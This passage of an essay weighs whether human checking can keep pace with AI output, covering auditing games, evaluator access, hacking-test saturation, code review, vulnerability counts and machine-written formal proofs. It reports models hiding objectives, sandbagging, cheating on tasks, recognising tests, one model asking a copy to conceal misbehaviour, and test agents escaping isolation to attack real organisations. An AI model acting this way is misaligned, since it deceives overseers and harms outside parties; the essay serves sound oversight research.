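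The study's design partly explains these results. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's research suggestions were likely to be useful, and the models are now several generations old. Ten other people did the same task without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. If differences this large are typical, choosing good checkers could matter more than adding average ones.

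Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, obtained a more encouraging result from 507 people. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

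The two studies can be reconciled by looking at how accurate their advisers were. Recchia and colleagues' participants had an adviser who was right three times out of four, so blind trust was hard to beat. In the newer study, the single adviser was no better than chance, so trusting it blindly was no better than guessing. Real models increasingly resemble the first adviser, or a much more accurate version of it. Checking their work then adds little to average accuracy but is useful for catching rare errors, which arguments for both sides seemed to help people do.

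Carro and colleagues also tested whether using more judges improves accuracy. When they combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Having people discuss the question for three to ten minutes added nothing to the debate. Judgments that people made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the total. A team short of labour could accept those judgments and spend its time on the others.

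Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. This result may not generalize to ordinary panels, because the experimenters had given almost equal numbers of judges true and false beliefs, and copies of one model mostly voted for the belief they had received. Panels of seven different judges improved from 58% to 64% when they deliberated, while panels of identical judges did not improve.

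AI can speed up human checking in routine legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people reviewed debt-collection cases where the court could rule without hearing from the defendant. Those with an AI assistant worked faster and more accurately. The paper cites an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may have worked better because readers can check a highlighted passage on the spot.

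If checking took 30% less time and builders worked no faster, the break-even ratio of checkers to builders would fall by 30%. However, legal complaints don't get harder to read each year, and nobody in the trial was trying to hide a problem from the students.

### Searching a model for a planted problem

An auditor has a harder job than a judge because nobody tells the auditor which claim to check. In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The company had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic later used methods from the exercise in audits of its own products.

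Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version of the auditing game model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They found that simple questioning no longer revealed the model's objective once they had trained it to resist. Using a tool that examines the model's internal activity, they did find a pattern that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but they are unsure whether an auditing team that noticed the pattern would have understood it.

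Unlike people, who know the answer after playing a game like this once, AI agents can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with the same kind of task found the hidden objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many copies worked in parallel and another layer of the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

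Running more copies therefore helped, but perhaps less than it could have. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 94% of the time. If Anthropic ran many more than four copies, they were probably making the same mistakes, or the system didn't always recognise a correct answer. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result.

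Two other agents handled different parts of an audit. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also marked many transcripts as potentially concerning, and a person then had to read them, so automating the search can create new review work.

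*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The AI investigator did best with tools that only query the model from outside, whereas in Anthropic's game, tools for examining the model's internals and training data had been essential. Some tools produced accurate leads but helped little because the investigator didn't use them well. Better tools may therefore help auditors less than tests of the tools alone suggest.

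In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three saboteurs to hide their sabotage. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could also be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

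The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three.

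The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and ended with two of five correct. Guessing would have produced two or three correct answers. The false accusations also matter for staffing, because each would delay a harmless model and take more work to resolve.

In an easier practice round, the auditors had done reasonably well with 40 person-hours, although they missed one of the two sandbagging models. The three results can't show how accuracy grows with hours, because the models became harder after the first round and the auditors had more access in the last. The limits also excluded preparation, so the total labour was higher.

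### From a gap in ability to a number of checkers

Elo ratings suggest one way to estimate how many overseers it takes to make up for a gap in ability. Suppose that a Guard catches a violation whenever it wins the game, that several Guards review the same case and make independent errors, and that an alarm from any one of them is enough. Guards rated 200 points below their opponent each catch 24% of violations, so three together catch more than half. At 400 points below, each catches 9%, and it takes eight to catch more than half. At 800 points below, it takes about 70.

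On these assumptions, a team that falls steadily further behind its models in ability needs exponentially more overseers to catch the same share of violations. Real teams would probably need even more, because overseers' mistakes are correlated and each extra overseer raises more false alarms. But a better method could sharply reduce the number. The monitors, for example, did much better once someone told them what to compare.

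But nobody knows which of these rows describes a real evaluator. Chatbot Arena rates models, and no comparable rating exists for a team of specialists with logs, software tools and their own AI assistants. The gap also depends on the task, so the same team might be ahead of a model when reviewing code and far behind it when looking for a concealed ability.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using in production the kind of scalable oversight protocols that Kenton and colleagues test, although Anthropic does use its auditing agents on new models. The paper also reports no known published work on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in a research project.

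A more useful experiment for staffing would keep the models, tools and access fixed and vary only the labour, perhaps giving separate teams 40, 160 and 640 hours. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Researchers could run the same test much more easily with AI agents, but it would measure how much an audit improves with more computing power, and the effect of more human labour might be different.

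## The record of the people who test frontier models

Outside evaluators seldom choose how long they have to test a model, because the developer decides when access begins and when the model is released. In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that their testing time had shrunk from weeks to days. METR's experience fits that account, though it involves two different companies. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and a year later it had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

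Meanwhile, the tests have become longer. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. The following summer, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a revised set of tasks, was about five times as long. Longer tasks take more time for models to attempt and for people to check.

Testers also told Axios that they often get a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and have to share it with other testers. Extra staff then help little. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a recent hacking test in which the median attempt used 73 million tokens. If a shared connection allowed five million tokens an hour, twelve attempts would take just over a week. Three evaluators who each wanted twelve attempts would need about three weeks, and a fourth would add about another week.

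Testing is also limited by money. EquiStamp's harder benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so the flaws alone for a test built around ten of them would cost up to $1 million. One frontier developer dismissed this concern, telling EquiStamp's Chris Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it would mean testing a model's hacking ability outside any closed environment.

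Access also comes with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

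### What METR could learn about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, come from the same data. They differ only in how METR scored the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
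| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. More testers could have run more attempts, but that wouldn't have settled which estimate to believe. Scoring a cheat as either a failure or a success means assuming whether the model could have done the task honestly. To find out, someone has to close each loophole and run the task again, and the model may then find another.

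METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This seems reasonable, but an evaluator who falls back on the trend will be slow to notice a model that departs from it, as two models did that spring, at least in hacking.

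### How long a hacking test stays useful

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public record of saturation. It tests models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without help. The institute had been adapting public hacking puzzles, but began designing its own ranges because it found the puzzles too simple and unrealistic (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

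One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves the systems that run industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so models can begin passing a test between one product launch and the next.

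The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

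| Range | First published results | First solved | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | February or March 2026 | April 2026 | Two months at most |
| Cooling Tower | February or March 2026 | May 2026 | Three months at most |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | On first use | None |

The first two ranges may have stayed useful for longer than the table suggests. AISI was already designing its own ranges by February 2025, so The Last Ones could have gone unsolved for up to 14 months. A range can also still distinguish between models after one has solved it. In May, Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

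Two models always solve Zero Energy, but they can still be ranked by how long they take and how much they cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At its median price, twelve runs cost around $2,000, far less than one engineer's pay for the five months that the range took to build. Because a test like this costs much more to develop than to run, the supply of people who can build new ranges matters more than the supply of people who can run them.

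The result could overstate or understate what the models can do. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and some standard protections were missing. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the test will separately measure whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance might have improved it.

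AISI's measurements also give a rough idea of how hard a new test has to be. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. If the length doubles every *d* months, a test whose hardest tasks are *k* times longer than today's models can manage will last about *d* × log₂ *k* months. At 4.7 months per doubling, a test meant to last two years needs its hardest tasks to be about 34 times longer than models can manage when the test is finished. If the test takes five months to build, those tasks must be about 70 times longer than models can manage when work starts.

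The longest task in AISI's set of narrower hacking problems takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. A task 34 times longer would take an expert about 400 hours, so timing one expert on it would take ten working weeks. Testers could need even longer tasks, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

AISI keeps the older problems usable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with the 100 million it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do.

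Other testers have had similar trouble. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater of the security firm Armadin says the firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. High scores can also be misleading. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the test.

One way to get harder tests is to use real software and hardware, which nobody has to make difficult on purpose, as the security company Irregular does in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The Elite challenges can therefore still measure some improvement in future models. But GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol had,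 so human ratings of difficulty are an uncertain guide to how long a test will stay useful.

A test that stays difficult may still be a poor guide to real use. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, says that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be after release, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Zero Energy has this weakness, since a model that can take over an undefended network might be caught within minutes on a defended one. The report also warns that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests.

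### Models that recognise a test

O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do or behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. In an early measurement, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked on being tested in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives a later figure of 20.6%.

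Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who work with the non-profit lab Transluce, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less confident about their own behaviour, less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and more likely to reason before answering. The effects were small on average and varied between models.

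In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, describes the effect a little differently, saying that models give AI lab employees more cautious answers. Both descriptions could be right, because a model can hedge more about itself while treating the user as more trustworthy. But they imply opposite errors, so no single correction would fix both. An evaluator whom the model treats as trustworthy may see it help with something it would refuse a stranger, while one who gets unusually careful answers may think it safer than it is.

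Adding testers helps less the more often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in a fraction *p* of the rest. Testers then need to run about 3/(*p*(1 − *r*)) tests to have a 95% chance of seeing any misbehaviour, and no number is enough if the model recognises every test. If *p* is 1%, they need about 300 tests when the model recognises none of them, 3,000 when it recognises 90% and 30,000 when it recognises 99%.

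Making tests harder to recognise is therefore more useful than running more of them, but it is difficult. AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer models, and that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

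Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Steinhardt replies that reviewing random samples of ordinary use doesn't help people anticipate problems before they happen. Both points seem right to me. Ordinary use is the best evidence of how often a known problem occurs, but it can't show how a model will respond to a new situation, such as its first real opportunity to sabotage its developer's research.

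Awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because a company that notices crude misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI told METR about one incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that telling an honest model from one that is good at avoiding detection requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a conventional test before release doesn't provide.

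### When the test does the damage

METR briefly investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during an OpenAI safety test. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The test revealed what the models could do, but it harmed another company.

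Government testers had a similar failure. AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and it kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests.

Hobbhahn argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, so outsiders should start testing it by that stage. Incidents like these also add to evaluators' work, because a team that builds a hard hacking test now also has to build a secure place to run it. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that tighter containment helps but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because people will struggle to confine a system far more intelligent than they are.

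More testing can add to the danger. If each run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an outside incident, the risk of at least one incident would be about 1% over 122 runs and 63% over 10,000. A larger testing effort therefore needs better containment to keep the total risk from rising.

### Checks that stopped work

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

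OpenAI has also interrupted training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

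The shelved model is better evidence that verification can work than the September pause. OpenAI had a standard, tested the model against it before release, and accepted the commercial cost of shelving it when it failed. The pause began only after the containment had failed.

Neither case shows that verification is keeping up. Catching one bad model shows that the tests detect some problems, but not how many they miss in the models that pass. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problems quickly, or the later model may have done better on tests that it recognised. The pauses were also short compared with the time it takes to build new tests. Together they lasted less than four weeks, while Zero Energy took five months. OpenAI had time to tighten its containment, but not to develop and validate a new generation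 of evaluations.

OpenAI has treated incomplete evidence about its models' hacking ability as a reason for caution. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its models might be approaching that level. SiliconANGLE quotes the company's conclusion about Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". AISI's results later supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

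Because of the rating, OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. This is a sensible response to a dangerous ability if the safeguards hold. But testers then have to verify the safeguards too, and the Zero Energy results can't be used for that because AISI ran those tests with the safeguards off.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

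CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers are coming to rely on evaluators, with California in the lead. Amodei's proposal would also have evaluators confirm that a company that promises to slow down does so. Amodei has said that outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

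Such access would address several of the problems outside testers describe. An evaluator working inside the company doesn't have to wait for a release date, and can examine training, internal use and incident records as well as the finished model. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic suggests that longer arrangements are practical.

Critics worry that evaluators would lose their independence. Chiodo predicts that people who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. It is hard to give auditors that access without creating the friendships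 Chiodo fears. Rotating them between companies, or having a regulator appoint and pay them, might reduce the pressure, though newcomers would need time to learn each company's systems.

Outside evaluators also face such pressure. Chan's remark about staying on a company's good side referred to testers who depend on voluntary access. An embedded evaluator with a guaranteed term and a right to publish could be more independent than an outsider who hopes to be invited back.

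The right to redact is harder to defend. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Amodei's rule against hiding unfavourable findings addresses part of this objection. But the most serious findings, such as a working way past the safeguards, may also be the most security-sensitive, and the public couldn't tell whether a redaction was justified or just convenient for the company. It would help to have a third party who could read the full version and rule on disputes. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had no such arbiter, so readers have only METR's word that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

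Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise that mirrors the development team role for role, because auditors can't examine a kind of work that none of them knows how to do. The minimum size of an audit team would then depend on the number of developer roles, not the number of developers. A company with 1,000 developers in 40 distinct roles would need at least 40 auditors, or one for every 25 developers, unless some auditors could cover several roles. If the company doubled the number of developers without adding roles, the minimum would still be 40, but each auditor would have twice as much work to examine.

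Some kinds of check probably don't require a verifier for every developer role. Without employing a counterpart for every engineer who trained GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI could establish that the model can break into a hardened network. Testing what a finished system does requires expertise in the danger, which may be quite different from the developers' expertise. Matching the developer's roles makes more sense for auditing how the company works, including whether its monitoring would catch sabotage or whether a promised slowdown is real. An auditor who doesn't understand how engineers allocate computing power could easily miss a training run under another name.

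## Checking against making in software, security and mathematics

AI has already multiplied the output of programmers, security researchers and mathematicians. All three fields had established ways of checking work before then, so their recent records show what happens to checking when work becomes much easier to produce.

### Code review after output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

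Developers started using AI at different times, which helped He and colleagues separate its effect from other changes. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among the developer's colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. On their more cautious estimate, AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Actual output per active developer rose further, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and reviewers had to deal with all of it. The study can't establish how much of the rise beyond the estimated effect came from AI.

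By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The pull requests had also grown, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review, which had covered about 19% of pull requests, rose to about 84%. Because the total had tripled, these percentages understate how much code went unread:

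| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, which may be about as much careful reading as people had time for. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

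The company avoided a large backlog, though AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. In terms of the break-even ratio, each checker got through more items, partly because each check involved less. A developer that monitors AI agents could also do less in each check and still truthfully report that it reviews everything they do.

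The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that quality held up. Someone has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. Reverting also suits mistakes that appear quickly and are easy to undo. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never prompt a revert.

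Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and repair it with another. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects, but they found that developers who had just merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. A more direct test would be to plant known defects before and after such a change and count how many get through, as Anthropic does when it tests its monitors with covert tasks.

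Automated reviewers have not removed the strain elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey of developers with interviews. Only 1% of respondents had never used AI in reviewing. Most used it to understand pull requests, and 89% reported checking whether the comments AI tools posted were valid, which adds review work. The study found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by AI-driven volume. Its correlations can't show whether AI review helps, because the interviews suggest that developers turn to it when they are already overwhelmed.

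AI developers show some of the same drift in their own public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analysed repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Because their rate was already low, part of the difference between them and others reflects who they are and what they work on. Private repositories, where developers build their main models, may be different.

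### Finding software flaws and fixing them

A publicly disclosed software security flaw normally receives a number in a public catalogue, known as a CVE. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

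Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws. VulnCheck says this share has been stable, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts show a smaller rise. Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37% over a year in which published flaws rose 105%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). That is an annual rate about two-thirds higher. All these numbers could still grow, since attackers may later exploit flaws that are already public.

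Many of the flaws that AI finds seem to be of little use to attackers. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that, for now, AI was helping people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer or more dangerous software has become.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes and releases a fix, and persuades the people who run the software to install it. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's November 2026 article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total were therefore marked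 as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent reports or fixes not yet recorded, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that repair is now the main limit on defence.

If AI tools report 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can repair 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month. Doubling the number of searchers would raise that growth to 1,700, while doubling the number of maintainers would cut it to 400. Better sorting would also help. If only 1.4% of flaws will ever be exploited and someone could identify them in advance, maintainers could concentrate on about one flaw in 70. Nobody can predict exploitation perfectly, but the potential benefit explains why security teams increasingly rank flaws by likelihood of attack as well as severity.

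Repair can speed up when one wealthy company controls the code. Talos, the threat-research unit of the network company Cisco, counted an average of about 100 security advisories in Microsoft's monthly releases before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and enough searching finds nearly all of them. Whether the surge levels off depends on how many flaws come with new code, and companies like the one He and colleagues studied are producing far more new code.

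A repair can also increase the danger to people who don't install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone still running the old one. Google's researchers think this may be easier to automate with AI than discovering unknown flaws, and report that attackers are getting better at it.

This is bad for the companies that Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Murphy and Stone argue that many of them have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. If breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 of expert labour and brings in $10,000 on average, criminals will leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the same firm with the same defences becomes worth attacking. AI should also let attackers develop exploits sooner, so even a firm that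 eventually matches today's best defenders could be too slow. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest only after suffering substantial damage.

They argue from economics and surveys of security practice, so they don't estimate how many more attacks to expect, but they do explain how AI could help defenders at the leading companies and leave most others worse off. Lohn lists two related disadvantages for defenders, who need greater reliability and face more bureaucracy. An attacker can retry a failed exploit, but a hasty patch that crashes a hospital's computers causes the harm it was meant to prevent. Better tools for finding flaws don't shorten the time it takes to test a patch and get permission to install it.

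### Proof, from 20 person-years to a day

In formal verification, people or AI systems write a computer-checkable proof that a program has a stated property. This used to take far more work than writing the program. A well-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other software on a machine may do. Anthropic says verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code took 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project, including design and new tools, at about 25 person-years, and thought it could repeat it in less than ten. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 20 lines for each line of code.

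Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

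These proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof, which showed that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude proved only that test programs built from each library can't crash with a memory error on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so a library could pass and still give wrong answers.

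Because the goal was narrower, people also didn't have to write 123 specifications. A memory error is the same kind of fault in every program, and the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check whether it crashes. The project converted those tests into formal statements, which Claude then tried to prove. While doing so, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

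In *lf-lean*, Theorem translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof into another proof language and proved each translation faithful. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three person-months to translate the statements and two and a half person-years, ten times as long, to verify the translations. AI models did 97% of the statements by themselves. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem's software derived the specification automatically from the original text, which is possible for a translation because the original already defines what counts as correct.

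Mathematics went through the same change at about the same time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

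The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was longer still, at 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logged that evening that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. One took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the other took just over three minutes on 64. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

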